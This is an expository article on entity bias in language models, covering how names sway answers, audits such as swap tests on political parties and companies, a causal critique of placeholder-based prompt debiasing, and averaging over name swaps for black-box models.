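# Debiasing language models through the prompt when their weights are inaccessible

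## What entity bias is and what access through an interface allows

Entity bias occurs when the name of an entity (a person, organisation, place or product) changes a language model's answer even though the text it was given already settles the question. In *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" and asked whether, in that context, Gates was Microsoft's founder or a visitor. GPT-3.5 answered "founder". Gates did found Microsoft, but the sentence describes a visit. When the researchers replaced the names with placeholders, each defined by a short list of similar people or companies, the model answered "visitor".

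Anyone with access to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, can try to remove entity bias through training. Many people who build on language models can only send text to a company's server and get text back, so they have to address the bias in the prompt.

The answer "founder" came from *parametric knowledge*, the facts a model stored in its weights during training. A *knowledge conflict* occurs when the prompt contradicts this knowledge. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) created such conflicts automatically in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. Their program took a question whose answer is a name, found the passage containing the answer, and replaced the name throughout. In their example, the altered passage has the United States declaring war on Taiwan in April 1917, but the model still answers "Germany" when asked whom the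 US fought in the First World War.

A passage can also conflict with a model's memory without anyone having tampered with the text. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, gave a version of GPT-3.5 a passage that named Elon Musk as chief executive of Twitter. The model answered "Jack Dorsey", because its training data ended before the last quarter of 2021. A model that follows the text would be right in this case but wrong in the Taiwan example, where the passage was false. Faithfulness to the text is what someone needs when extracting facts from contracts or news reports, whereas someone who asks a general question with no document attached needs the model's memory.

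Entity bias is also slightly broader than knowledge conflict. In the Gates example, the model gave the relation it had stored instead of the one the sentence described, even though the two are compatible, since a man can found a company and later visit one of its buildings.

### When a name should count

Names carry information that a model should use. Wang and colleagues point out that choosing between the relations "born in city" and "born in country" requires knowing whether the name refers to a city or a country. They call the fact that Gates is a person *predictive* information and the fact that he founded Microsoft *biasing* information. Which facts count as biasing depends on the question. If a user asks who founded Microsoft and supplies no passage, the fact that misled GPT-3.5 above is the correct answer.

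That is why the definition requires the text to already settle the question. A second example from Zhou and colleagues does not meet this condition. The passage states only that Bill Gates was born in Seattle, and when asked whether he founded Microsoft, GPT-3.5 answers "yes". Zhou and colleagues wanted "I don't know", which is the right answer for a tool that should report only what a document contains. But the model's mistake is a failure to abstain, not entity bias, because the text supports no answer that the name could have displaced.

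Names can also trigger *social bias*, a tilt for or against groups such as women or older people. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for this by giving five small open-weight models thirty sentences with a blank and having each model choose between two first names, 300,000 times in all. Overall, the models favoured names that were female, older, more popular and more typical of white Americans, although the order in which the two names appeared mattered more than any of these. A first name alone doesn't identify a particular person, so the model has no stored fact about its bearer to use. The sentences don't determine which name is correct either, though in the one about somebody who "just celebrated a 45th birthday", a name that was popular in the 1980s is the better guess.

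The two biases overlap in practice, since a politician's name usually reveals both the politician's identity and sex. The distinction still matters when choosing a remedy, because a method that hides one person behind a list of similar people can remove the effect of what the model has learned about that person without changing what it associates with the group they all belong to. Such a method would be of little help when a model ranks job applicants.

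### Levels of access

Users can interact with a *black-box model* only by sending and receiving text. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, inspect and change. Some models allow a level of access between these two, and what a user can do about entity bias depends on that level.

| Access | What the user gets | What it adds for work on entity bias |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The answer | Rewriting prompts, swapping names, counting changed answers |
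| Output probabilities | The answer and the probability of each alternative | Measuring shifts too small to change the answer; rejecting answers of low confidence |
| Fine-tuning through the vendor | A customised model that stays on the vendor's servers | Training on examples whose answers follow the text |
| Full weights | The model itself | Inspecting and editing internal computations; changing the training objective |

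Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) describe similar levels of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Black-box access is limited to queries and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as output probabilities. White-box access opens the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes on its way to an answer) and the gradients (how the output would respond to a small change in those numbers). It also allows fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. Fine-tuning through a vendor does not fit neatly into these levels, because the vendor allows one white-box technique and withholds the rest.

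A user who sees output probabilities could catch some of the conflicts by discarding low-confidence answers. Longpre and colleagues found that their model was less confident on the altered passage than on the original about 74% of the time when the questions resembled the training data, and 64% to 69% of the time when they did not. As they say, this filtering replaces wrong answers with missing ones, and the model still ignores the text.

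The two middle steps, output probabilities and fine-tuning, have become harder to find. Anthropic's documentation page *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists output probabilities among the request fields that the compatibility interface ignores. A thread on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reproduces the error message that users can expect from GPT-5 models: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes a service in which a customer uploads at least ten example prompts with the desired outputs, OpenAI updates the weights, and the customer receives the name of a new model to call. OpenAI closed that service to organisations new to fine-tuning in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new training jobs after 6 January 2027. These are only two vendors, but their customers' realistic options are moving towards text-only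 access or another developer's open-weight model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least text-only access, because the outputs show how the deployed system behaves in practice. But the objections of Casper and colleagues also apply here. Black-box results depend on which inputs the tester thought to try, and the tester cannot study parts of the system separately, such as a filter in front of the model. An outside user can establish that a name changes the answer, but not where in the system this happens.

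Vendors can also withdraw a model. Wang and colleagues ran their black-box experiments on text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, as did Zhou and colleagues. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company shut the model down on 4 January 2024, so nobody outside OpenAI can rerun those experiments on it.

### Observing and intervening

Work on entity bias borrows its vocabulary from the study of cause and effect. Rain, for example, both brings out umbrellas and delays buses, so someone who only watches the street might conclude that umbrellas delay buses. Rain is a *confounder*, a variable that influences two others and so creates a misleading association between them. The observer could test the conclusion by handing out umbrellas on a dry morning, and the buses would run on time. Setting a variable to a value from outside in this way is an *intervention*, written do(X), and its result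 can differ from what observation alone would suggest.

Rain delays buses because cars slow down and the buses get stuck behind them. Slow traffic is a *mediator*, a variable through which one variable affects another. If the buses had their own lane, most of the delay would go away even when it rained.

Training text is observational data. If sentences that mention Gates and Microsoft together are often about the founding, the two names and the relation "founder" will be correlated in the data, whatever a particular sentence says. A user who changes a name in the prompt and leaves every other word alone is making an intervention. In a causal diagram, the entity is a confounder if the writer had Gates in mind and this shaped both the sentence and the expected answer. It is a mediator if the sentence introduces the name and the name then affects the answer. Wang and colleagues note that statistical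 observation alone cannot determine which diagram is right.

### Two measures

The *memorization ratio*, which Longpre and colleagues introduced, applies to knowledge conflicts. A tester alters a passage so that it supports a new answer and then counts two things. The share of responses that give the remembered answer is $p_o$ (o for original), and the share that give the answer the text now supports is $p_s$ (s for substitute). The ratio is

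$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}.$$

Zhou and colleagues report a typical level of bias before any debiasing. They kept only questions that text-davinci-003 answered correctly without a passage, to ensure that it remembered the answers, and then used a plain prompt to supply passages in which the answer had been replaced. The model gave the substitute in 59.0% of cases and the remembered answer in 32.1%, so remembered answers made up 35.2% of the two combined (32.1/(32.1 + 59.0)). On a second task, naming the relation between two entities, this ratio was 22.5%. For Llama-2-7B-chat, a much smaller open-weight model, the ratios on the two tasks were 44.6% and 81.6%.

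The ratio leaves out every response that is neither the old answer nor the new one. Such responses were at least 8.9% of the total in the first of these experiments, and the share can be much larger. Longpre and colleagues found that their T5 model, trained on Google's Natural Questions dataset, rarely gave the substitute more than half the time and gave the original at most 20% of the time, so a large part of its responses were something else, usually wrong. The memorization ratio needs to be reported with accuracy, because a model that gave the supported answer to one question in ten and nonsense to the other nine would have a perfect ratio of zero.

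A low ratio can also mean that the model never knew the original answer. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) makes this point about a version of the ratio that keeps one question about one entity fixed and varies only the passages. Filtering for questions the model can already answer, as Zhou and colleagues did, mostly solves this problem. The altered text also causes some of the apparent reliance on memorized answers. When Longpre and colleagues asked people to find the answers in passages, people succeeded for 82% of those with a substituted name of the same type and 91% of the originals.

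The *swap test* does not rely on a fact the model has memorised. The tester writes a text that determines the answer whichever entity it names, changes only the name, and records whether the model's answer changes. A change indicates bias, whereas in a knowledge conflict the right answer changes with the name and a biased model gives the same answer anyway. The swap test therefore suits judgements such as whether a company looks risky, where a model may have a general leaning but no single memorised answer.

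Anyone with text-only access can run this test, but it has two limits. First, models usually pick their words partly at random, so the answer may change between two runs of the same prompt, and the tester has to turn the randomness down or repeat the query. Second, the text shows only changes large enough to flip the answer. For example, a name that raises the probability of "high risk" from 55% to 90% doesn't change the most likely answer.

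### Two audits from 2026

Newer models might no longer show entity bias. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) ran the swap test on sixteen open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Aya and Mistral families, and they describe the study as the largest bias audit to date. They used 984 politicians, a list of countries and territories, and 1,200 companies, with four labelling tasks for each group. The tasks for countries included judging the credibility of an action and the seriousness of a legal breach, and those for companies included judging financial risk and product quality. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote about a thousand sentences per task with an X in place of the name. In one sentence, X publishes an ambitious policy plan whose funding claims collapse when partners ask for proof, and the right label is "not credible" whether X is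 Sweden or Algeria. With three languages (English, Russian and Chinese) and four prompt phrasings, the design yields about 1.9 billion data points.

Their score uses output probabilities. Each label has a weight, higher for more favourable labels, and the raw score $s$ of an entity in a sentence is the average weight under the model's probabilities. Elbouanani and colleagues then compare it with the scores of all the other entities in the same sentence,

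$$\delta=\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean over entities and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, and average $\delta$ over the sentences of a task. Zero means that the name fares like the average name. If names had only random effects, an average over a thousand sentences should land within a few hundredths of zero.

Many names landed a long way from it. Sweden scored +0.62 and North Korea −1.26, Google +0.82 and the Venezuelan state oil company PDVSA −0.59, Jacinda Ardern +0.55 and Donald Trump −0.87. The group averages are smaller and point the same way:

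- Politicians from the centre to the left averaged 0.040, and those of the right and far right −0.052. Women averaged 0.075 and men −0.019, so social bias is mixed into these scores.
- Western industrialised countries averaged 0.277, and the Global South −0.053.
- Western companies scored above companies from the Global South (0.045 against −0.023), and the defence, pharmaceutical and property sectors scored below average.

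The direction of the bias sometimes depended on the task. Israel's average score was positive in three tasks (0.149) but negative (−0.427) when the models judged breaches of international law. Finance companies scored well on product quality but badly on regulatory violations. Prompting in Russian or Chinese shrank the scores to less than half their English size but did not change the pattern. Russian and Chinese entities even did worse in their own languages than in English. The four prompt wordings made little difference, which is a first sign that rephrasing an instruction does little to reduce the bias a name triggers.

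Synthetic sentences could produce biases that don't appear with real text, so Elbouanani and colleagues repeated the test on news text, tweets, financial reports and fact-checked statements with the names masked. For the two versions of Llama-3-70B, the scores from real and synthetic sentences correlated at between 0.74 and 0.98. It is less clear that the sentences determine their labels as firmly as the design requires. The choice between "credible" and "not credible" is usually clear, but other tasks use four, five or six grades, and a sentence about blocked aid and mass displacement could reasonably count as "high" or "critical" urgency. When more than one label fits the text, it is not obviously wrong for a model to use knowledge about the country. Elbouanani and colleagues concede that some differences may reflect something like world knowledge rather than unfairness.

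Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, reduced the bias but did not change the directions of the biases. The size of the reduction is unclear because the paper gives the same pair of figures (0.346 with tuning, 0.432 without) for both the size of the bias and its variation between languages. Larger models had a higher average bias magnitude (0.105) than smaller ones (0.076). Because the formula divides by the spread within each sentence, these magnitudes mostly capture how consistently a name ranks high or low from sentence to sentence, rather than how much its probability shifts. A large model with slight but very consistent leanings could therefore score higher than a small one with strong but erratic leanings.

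Earlier evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models of 60 million to 11 billion parameters and found that the memorization ratio rose with size. Zhou and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to update a remembered answer when a prompt contradicted it. Following an explicit correction and staying neutral about a famous name may well be different abilities, so scale could improve one without improving the other.

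Elbouanani and colleagues left out closed models because querying them at this scale would have cost too much. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, cover two of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, alongside several small open-weight models. They took 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish, and kept only the clauses that propose an action. Each model voted on every motion with no party named, and then again with the motion attributed to each party in turn (fifteen in the Netherlands, nine in Norway, ten in Spain). Their Entity Bias Index for a model $l$ and a party $x$ is the average change in the vote,

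$$\mathrm{EBI}_l(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(R_l(x,i)-R_l(-,i)\bigr)\times 100\%,$$

where $R$ is 1 for a vote in favour and 0 for a vote against, and the dash stands for no party. An index of −10% means that naming the party cost it, on balance, the model's support on ten motions in a hundred. Flips in opposite directions cancel, so an index near zero does not prove that the name had no effect.

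Naming a party in the prompt most clearly hurt those on the right and far right: the PVV and FvD in the Netherlands, the Progress Party in Norway, and the PP and Vox in Spain. GPT-4o mini became much less favourable to such parties in all three countries. Gains were weaker and less consistent. Llama-2-7B became more favourable to parties of most kinds when they were named, while Mistral-7B became less favourable to nearly every Norwegian party but showed little negative bias in the Netherlands or Spain.

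Under the strict definition, this is a borderline case of entity bias, because a motion's text does not settle whether one should vote for it, and a human legislator might reasonably read a proposal differently on learning who wrote it. The experiment does show that a party label alone can change the votes of models whose weights users cannot access.

Neither audit includes the strongest models of late 2026. The closed models that Chen and colleagues tested are now old, and OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027. Users have to run the swap test on the newest closed models themselves.

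## The causal argument for editing the input

Wang and colleagues argue that editing the input is a principled remedy for entity bias because it approximates a causal intervention on the entity. They base two methods on this argument: the placeholders in the Gates example and a training procedure for open-weight models. The argument starts from standard mathematics, but the steps from there to a prompt are less secure.

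### Two graphs and one formula

Wang and colleagues draw two causal graphs relating the input text X, the entity E named in it, and the model's answer Y. In both, arrows run from X and E to Y, because the answer depends on what the text describes and on what the model has learned about the name. The graphs differ only in the direction of the arrow between X and E. In the first, E is a confounder because it also influences X, as when a journalist sets out to write about Gates. In the second, E is a mediator because the text determines which name appears in it.

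Causal theory has a standard correction for a confounder, called *back-door adjustment*:

$$P(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_E P(Y\mid X,E)\,P(E).$$

The "back door" is the path that leads from X backwards to E and then on to Y. It creates an association between X and Y that X did not cause. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of their statistics textbook, derive the formula by operating on the graph. Someone who sets X from outside removes every other influence on X, so the arrow from E to X disappears. Two things stay as they were: how common each entity is, $P(E)$, and how the answer responds to a given text and entity, $P(Y\mid X,E)$. Writing $P_m$ for probabilities in the modified graph, the law of total probability gives

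$$P_m(Y\mid X)=\sum_E P_m(Y\mid X,E)\,P_m(E\mid X).$$

Removing the arrow makes X independent of E, so $P_m(E\mid X)$ equals $P_m(E)$. Both remaining terms equal their counterparts in the original graph, and substituting those counterparts gives the adjustment formula.

An example with invented numbers shows what the formula does. Let X be the sentence "___ went to Microsoft Building 99", with a gap where the name stood. Suppose that a model answers "founder" with probability 0.8 when Gates fills the gap, 0.2 when a second name does, and 0.05 for every other name. Gates and the second name each account for a tenth of all names, and the others for the remaining eight tenths. The adjusted probability of "founder" is

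$$0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.1+0.05\times0.8=0.14.$$

Someone who only observed such sentences would get a higher figure, because Gates turns up more often in sentences about Microsoft than elsewhere. If he filled the gap in 60% of them, the second name in 20%, and all other names together in the remaining 20%, the observed probability of "founder" would be 0.53. This differs from 0.14 only because each name is weighted by $P(E\mid X)$ instead of $P(E)$. In both calculations, the model answers "founder" 80% of the time when Gates fills the gap.

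The formula requires an observable confounder, such as a name in a text. *Causal Prompting* (2024) assumes a hidden confounder, so it uses a different correction, front-door adjustment.

### Moving the correction to the input

Applying the formula requires an estimate of $P(Y\mid X,E)$. One earlier method estimated such quantities by hiding the sentence to see what the model would predict from the names alone, and others hid or replaced the names. Wang and colleagues argue that none of these methods measures a name's effect precisely, because the models are too complex.

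Their own proposal adds a variable M, the model's input layer. In an open-weight model, M can be the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model first converts words. In a black-box model, M is the prompt. Each layer of a language model works on the output of the layer before it, so the later layers receive only the information about the text that M passes on. The model's weights store the fact that Gates founded Microsoft, and the name in the input triggers it. If nothing in M identifies Gates, the later layers still store that fact but receive no cue connecting it to this sentence.

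Wang and colleagues add that $P(M\mid X,E)$ is easier to estimate than $P(Y\mid X,E)$, since nobody has to run the whole model. This is true, but almost trivially so: once the sentence and the name are known, so is the input. Averaging over names then gives

$$P(M\mid do(X))=\sum_E P(M\mid X,E)\,P(E),$$

which amounts to a lottery over inputs in which, with the invented numbers, the sentence about Gates has one chance in ten. To get from the lottery to an answer, someone still has to run the model on the inputs drawn:

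$$P(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_M P(Y\mid M)\,P(M\mid do(X)).$$

So moving to M only postpones the heavy computation, unless a single input can replace all the random draws. Wang and colleagues use such an input. At test time, their training method gives the model a central point among the embeddings of similar names, and their prompt method gives it a placeholder and a list of names. *Causal-LLaVA* (2025), which deals with models that process images as well as text, similarly uses internal features averaged by object category, because full adjustment would take too much sampling.

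Averaging the inputs and then computing one answer generally gives a different result from computing an answer for each input and averaging the answers. The invented example shows this even when the averaging happens late in the process. Averaging the log-odds of "founder" (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) and converting the result back to a probability gives about 0.09 instead of 0.14. That gap is small, but the formula doesn't limit its size, and it isn't even clear what the average of three names in a prompt would be.

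The premise about blocking is sounder. When Wang and colleagues used placeholders without a list of names, GPT-3.5's memorization ratio fell to zero, although its accuracy also dropped sharply. But the method they recommend puts the original name back into the prompt as one item in a list. This reduces the biasing information in the input, which is a weaker condition than the argument assumed.

### Confounder or mediator

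Wang and colleagues present the two graphs as equivalent. Both can describe the same joint distribution, because Bayes' theorem allows either order of factors:

$$P(X)\,P(E\mid X)\,P(Y\mid X,E)=P(E)\,P(X\mid E)\,P(Y\mid X,E).$$

*Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) proves that two graphs fit the same observational data exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same "uncoupled head-to-head" nodes, meaning variables with arrows from two others that have no direct connection. In both entity graphs, Y receives arrows from X and E, but an arrow also connects X and E, so neither graph has such a node. Reversing the arrow between X and E therefore doesn't change which observational data the graph can fit.

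The causal role of a third variable affects what happens under an intervention. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell show this with data on 700 patients, some of whom took a drug. If the third variable is gender, which affects both who takes the drug and who recovers, adjusting for it gives a recovery rate of 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without. If the third variable is blood pressure at the end of the study, which the drug itself affects, there is no arrow into the treatment for the intervention to remove, so $P(Y\mid do(X))$ equals $P(Y\mid X)$. Adjusting for blood pressure would give the wrong answer. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, call this mistake overcontrol bias, because it blocks part of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

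The same applies to the entity. With the invented numbers, setting the text gives "founder" a probability of 0.14 if the entity is a confounder and 0.53 if it is a mediator. Wang and colleagues write that back-door adjustment is a possible remedy because entities are either confounders or mediators, but this doesn't follow for mediators.

Under the mediator graph, the weighted sum can still be justified as the answer to a different question. Cinelli and colleagues note that controlling for a mediator is appropriate when estimating the *controlled direct effect*, the effect of X while an intervention holds the mediator constant. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) describes a version in which the mediator takes a random value from a known distribution. In the example, this means setting the sentence and drawing the name at random with weights 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The result is again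 0.14, provided no hidden variable affects both the name and the answer. But this procedure intervenes on both the sentence and the name, so writing it as do(X) alone leaves out the intervention on the name.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, offer a more thorough way out. They were working on a different problem, how to divide the credit for an algorithm's output among its inputs, and they separate the features of an object in the world from the values that someone enters into the algorithm. Whatever caused what in the world, the values entered cause the output. To find the effect of setting some of them, one fixes those and averages over the others, drawn from their ordinary distribution:

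$$E[Y\mid do(X_T=x_T)]=E[f(x_T,X_{\bar T})].$$

Here $f$ is the algorithm, $T$ is the set of inputs held fixed, and $\bar T$ is the rest. For entity bias, $T$ contains the sentence with its gap and $\bar T$ contains the name. The formula again gives 0.14, whether the journalist thought first of Gates or of the building.

Janzing and colleagues also show why the averaging weights must not depend on the fixed input. They imagine an algorithm with two yes/no inputs that always agree, which returns the first and ignores the second. The ignored input gets zero credit when the weights are unconditional, but a quarter of a point, up or down, when they depend on the fixed input.

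This answers the objection about the two graphs, but it also narrows the claim. For Janzing and colleagues, Y is the output of a system rather than a fact about the world. Wang and colleagues call Y the label but also use the arrows to describe what language models rely on, so their Y sometimes means the correct answer and sometimes the model's answer. If Y is the model's answer, which is the defensible reading, the adjusted value describes how the model behaves when names vary, not whether its answer is correct.

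### Names are part of the text

The formula also contains terms that are undefined when X is a complete sentence that includes the entity's name. If X is "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99", then X already determines that E is Bill Gates, so the probability of an answer given X and the entity Jeff Bezos is undefined. Back-door adjustment requires *overlap*, also called positivity, which means that each text must be possible with each entity. When X includes the name, nearly every pair is impossible.

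Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, analyse a closely related problem: whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. Topic and writing level could confound the comparison. Adjusting for the whole text would account for both, but the text also reveals whether the email is polite, so the probability of politeness given the text is always 0 or 1. They therefore train a model to condense each text, keeping what matters for confounding and discarding what only indicates politeness.

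Names are easier to handle than politeness because they occupy identifiable words. A user can cut the name out and define X as what remains, as in the invented example. Since a language model will respond to any text, the user can also create the missing combinations by putting Bezos's name, or anyone else's, in the gap. This turns an observational problem into an experiment. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell point out that a randomised experiment needs no adjustment formula because randomisation has already removed the arrow.

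The overlap problem remains only where a combination makes no sense. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in language models that assess the urgency of emergency patients, swaps gender and first name while leaving symptoms, vital signs and medical history unchanged. It has to exclude pregnancies and complaints of the prostate, testicles, ovaries and cervix, since the swapped patient could not have them. Similarly, a sentence about a central bank's interest-rate decision makes no sense with a shoe manufacturer's name in place of the bank's. If a model gives a strange answer to such a sentence, the cause may be the implausible combination rather than the name itself.

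An intervention should also change only what it is meant to change. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell state this as an assumption of no side effects. In their example, a patient who has to take a drug despite religious objections may respond differently from one who was simply assigned it. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) treats side effects as normal in text, because a language model that rewrites a passage to strengthen one feature usually changes related features too. The paper bounds the resulting error by $2L\delta$, where $\delta$ measures how much the rest of the text still differs after controls and $L$ measures how sharply the outcome can respond to such differences.

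By this standard, swapping one name for another is a fairly clean edit. A placeholder is less clean because it adds an artificial token and a sentence of instructions to the prompt, and either could affect the answer. Wang and colleagues say one advantage of their training method is that it doesn't rely on a model's response to unnatural text, but their prompt method lacks this advantage.

### One prompt produces one answer

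In their placeholder prompt, Wang and colleagues tell the model to assume that the subject "is one of" several people and the object one of several companies. The model receives all the names in a single text and produces a single answer. Although the prompt reads like a request for an average, the procedure doesn't make the model answer separately for each name, weight the answers and add them up.

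Wang and colleagues' own results suggest that the model doesn't compute the adjustment formula. They normally shuffle the lists of people and companies. When they instead put the original person and the original company in the same position in their respective lists, the memorization ratio rose significantly. They conclude that the model had matched the two originals with each other. The formula is a sum, and the order of its terms doesn't change its value, so a model computing it would not have reacted to the positions.

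Even a model that averaged perfectly over a short list of names would not return the quantity in the formula, because the list weights names differently from $P(E)$. In the invented example, equal weights for Gates, the second name and one of the others give 0.35 instead of 0.14. Using a short list of similar names still makes sense, because the literal $P(E)$ covers every name, and averaging over cities, countries and people alike would destroy the information that distinguishes "born in city" from "born in country". But this restriction comes from common sense about the task, not from the back-door formula, which also doesn't determine how similar the names should be.

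A prompt edit also leaves the model's weights unchanged. They still encode the association between Gates and founding Microsoft, so the next user who sends the unedited sentence can get "founder" again. This is an objection to the word "debiasing" more than to the formula, whose derivation assumes that $P(Y\mid X,E)$ stays the same. But it also means that adjustment averages the model's biases without correcting any of them. Steve Jobs and Jeff Bezos, the two names listed with Gates in the original example, also founded technology companies. If a model answered "founder" with probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for the three men, the average would be 0.7, which is little better than the 0.8 for Gates.

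### Behaviour as the test

Wang and colleagues' method can be useful even if all of this is true, because it doesn't have to estimate $P(Y\mid do(X))$. It only needs to produce an input that carries less of the biasing information and enough of the other information, and anyone with text-only access can check whether it does.

The swap test checks the placeholder method by running all of it, including the search for similar names, on each version of the sentence. Elbouanani and colleagues define entity bias by the same criterion, without a causal graph or a distribution over entities. If the model's answer depends only on the sentence, every term $P(Y\mid X,E)$ in the sum has the same value, so the weights on those terms don't affect the result, and the confounder and mediator graphs agree. A model that always answered "visitor" would also pass, so the tester has to measure accuracy as well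 as invariance.

This defence works, but it gives up much of the causal argument's appeal. If edits are judged by the model's behaviour, the argument provides no reason to prefer placeholders over any other edit that scores as well, such as adding the words "in the given context". The results also hold only for the tested model version, names and kinds of text. "Intervention" is still a fair description of what the user does to the prompt, since the user sets the name from outside, but it is misleading if it suggests that the model's answer equals the adjusted probability.

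### Averaging over real name swaps

A user who wants something closer to the formula can compute the average outside the model. The user removes the name, draws a replacement from a chosen pool, sends the completed text, records the answer and repeats this with new names. After $k$ calls, the estimated probability of an answer $y$ is the share of calls that returned it:

$$\hat p(y)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[\,Y(t,e_i)=y\,],$$

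where $t$ is the text with its gap, $e_i$ the name in call $i$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the answer is $y$ and 0 otherwise. If the user draws the names according to $P(E)$, the expected value of this estimate is exactly the adjusted probability for the model. The method needs neither output probabilities nor any assumption about how a model interprets a list.

Researchers already use this computation for another purpose. *SAFER* (2020) aims to guarantee that an attacker cannot change a classifier's result by substituting synonyms. It randomly replaces words in a sentence with words from a predefined set, classifies each version, and returns the most frequent class. *CluCERT* (2025) applies the same idea to large language models. If only the names vary, this method picks the answer with the highest adjusted probability, and justifying it requires no causal graph.

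The drawback is the number of calls. In the invented example, where the adjusted probability of "founder" is 0.14, the standard error is about 0.08 after 20 calls and 0.035 after 100. A user who wants only an answer, not an estimate, needs far fewer calls. With five random names and a majority vote, "founder" would win about 2% of the time, compared with 80% for a single call that names Gates. Voting helps only if most names in the pool lead to the right answer. If the pool consisted of the three founders, for whom the probability of "founder" is 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, voting would make the error more frequent.

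A text with three names and five alternatives for each allows 125 combinations, so the user has to sample from them. The user also has to apply each replacement consistently throughout the passage and, when the answer is itself a name, translate it back to the original before counting votes. The pool of replacement names determines which influence the average removes. One of the control conditions in *EQUITRIAGE* replaces a patient's name with another from the same gender and racial group, for example "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". Averaging over such a pool would remove the effect of the individual name but preserve whatever the model associates with Black women.

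Wang and colleagues say that their placeholder method works with any black-box model "without additional cost". This slightly understates the cost, because the method first queries a model for similar entities and, for reading-comprehension questions, also uses a model to find and replace the names. Still, a user can store the list for a given entity and then needs only one call per question, whereas averaging needs at least several. Their black-box experiments compared the placeholder with other prompt wordings but not with averaging over swaps, so they don't show how much accuracy the cheaper method loses. Several extra calls cost little for a few important decisions with short texts, but for millions of long documents the expense may outweigh the harm from the bias.

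## Replacing a name with a placeholder defined by similar names

The placeholder method of Wang and colleagues requires nothing more than text-only access. It hides the name that would trigger the model's memory, then gives the model a rough idea of what kind of thing the name stood for. There are four steps:

1. Replace the name with a neutral token, the *placeholder*, in both the text and the question.
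2. Ask the model to name a few entities similar to the original one. For Bill Gates, these might be Steve Jobs and Jeff Bezos. They are the *neighbouring entities*.
3. Write a definition according to which the placeholder can be the original entity or any of its neighbours, with the names in shuffled order.
4. Put the definition before the edited text and question, and send everything as one prompt.

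The sentence about Gates contains two names, so it needs two placeholders and two lists. With Google and Meta as Microsoft's neighbours, the prompt changes like this:

| Part of the prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | (none) | Assume that [SUBJECT] is one of Steve Jobs, Bill Gates and Jeff Bezos. Assume that [OBJECT] is one of Microsoft, Google and Meta. |
| Context | Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99. | [SUBJECT] went to [OBJECT] Building 99. |
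| Question | What is the relation between Bill Gates and Microsoft in this context? | What is the relation between [SUBJECT] and [OBJECT] in this context? |
| Options | founder, visitor | founder, visitor |

This is the kind of edit that changed GPT-3.5's answer from "founder" to "visitor".

The definition is meant to preserve the predictive information. All three men had careers in business, so any of them could found a company, work for one or visit one. All three companies have founders and office buildings. This is enough for a model to interpret "went to" and rule out relations such as "born in". The biasing information is that Gates founded Microsoft. Both names are still in the prompt, but the prompt no longer links Gates to Microsoft in particular. Only one of the nine possible pairs of a man and a company in the table consists of a founder and his company.

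### Results on one model

Wang and colleagues tested the method *zero-shot* on text-davinci-003, with no worked examples in the prompts. The model proposed two neighbours for each name. For relation extraction, it had to name the relation between two entities in sentences from Re-TACRED, a relabelled version of an older dataset. For reading comprehension, it answered questions from Natural Questions using passages with altered facts.

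Accuracy on reading comprehension is measured by *exact match*, the share of answers identical to the expected one. For relation extraction, it is measured by the *F1 score*, which combines the share of reported relations that are correct with the share of true relations that the model finds.

The baselines were other prompt wordings, including opinion-based prompts, which present the passage as somebody's statement and ask for that person's view. When the prompts contained no task instructions, the placeholder method beat the best baseline by 20.5 exact-match points in reading comprehension. In relation extraction, it cut the memorization ratio by 17.6 points.

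These effects are large, but Wang and colleagues report both as "up to" figures. The gain should be smaller when the prompt already contains careful instructions, presumably because telling a model how to use the text has some of the same effect as the placeholder. The two figures also measure different things. The 20.5 points are a gain in accuracy, which could come from the model recalling fewer old answers or from it making fewer errors of other kinds.

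Wang and colleagues didn't compare the placeholder with an obvious alternative, *counterfactual demonstrations*, which are worked examples in the prompt whose text contradicts known facts and whose answers follow the text. They also didn't test the two together, so a user with room for both in a prompt can't tell from these results whether using both works better than using one.

All of this evidence also comes from a single model, which is no longer available. OpenAI recommended gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as a replacement, but it is a different model, so a rerun on it would not be a replication.

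### What each part of the prompt contributes

Wang and colleagues also ran *ablations*, tests that remove one part of a method to see what it contributed.

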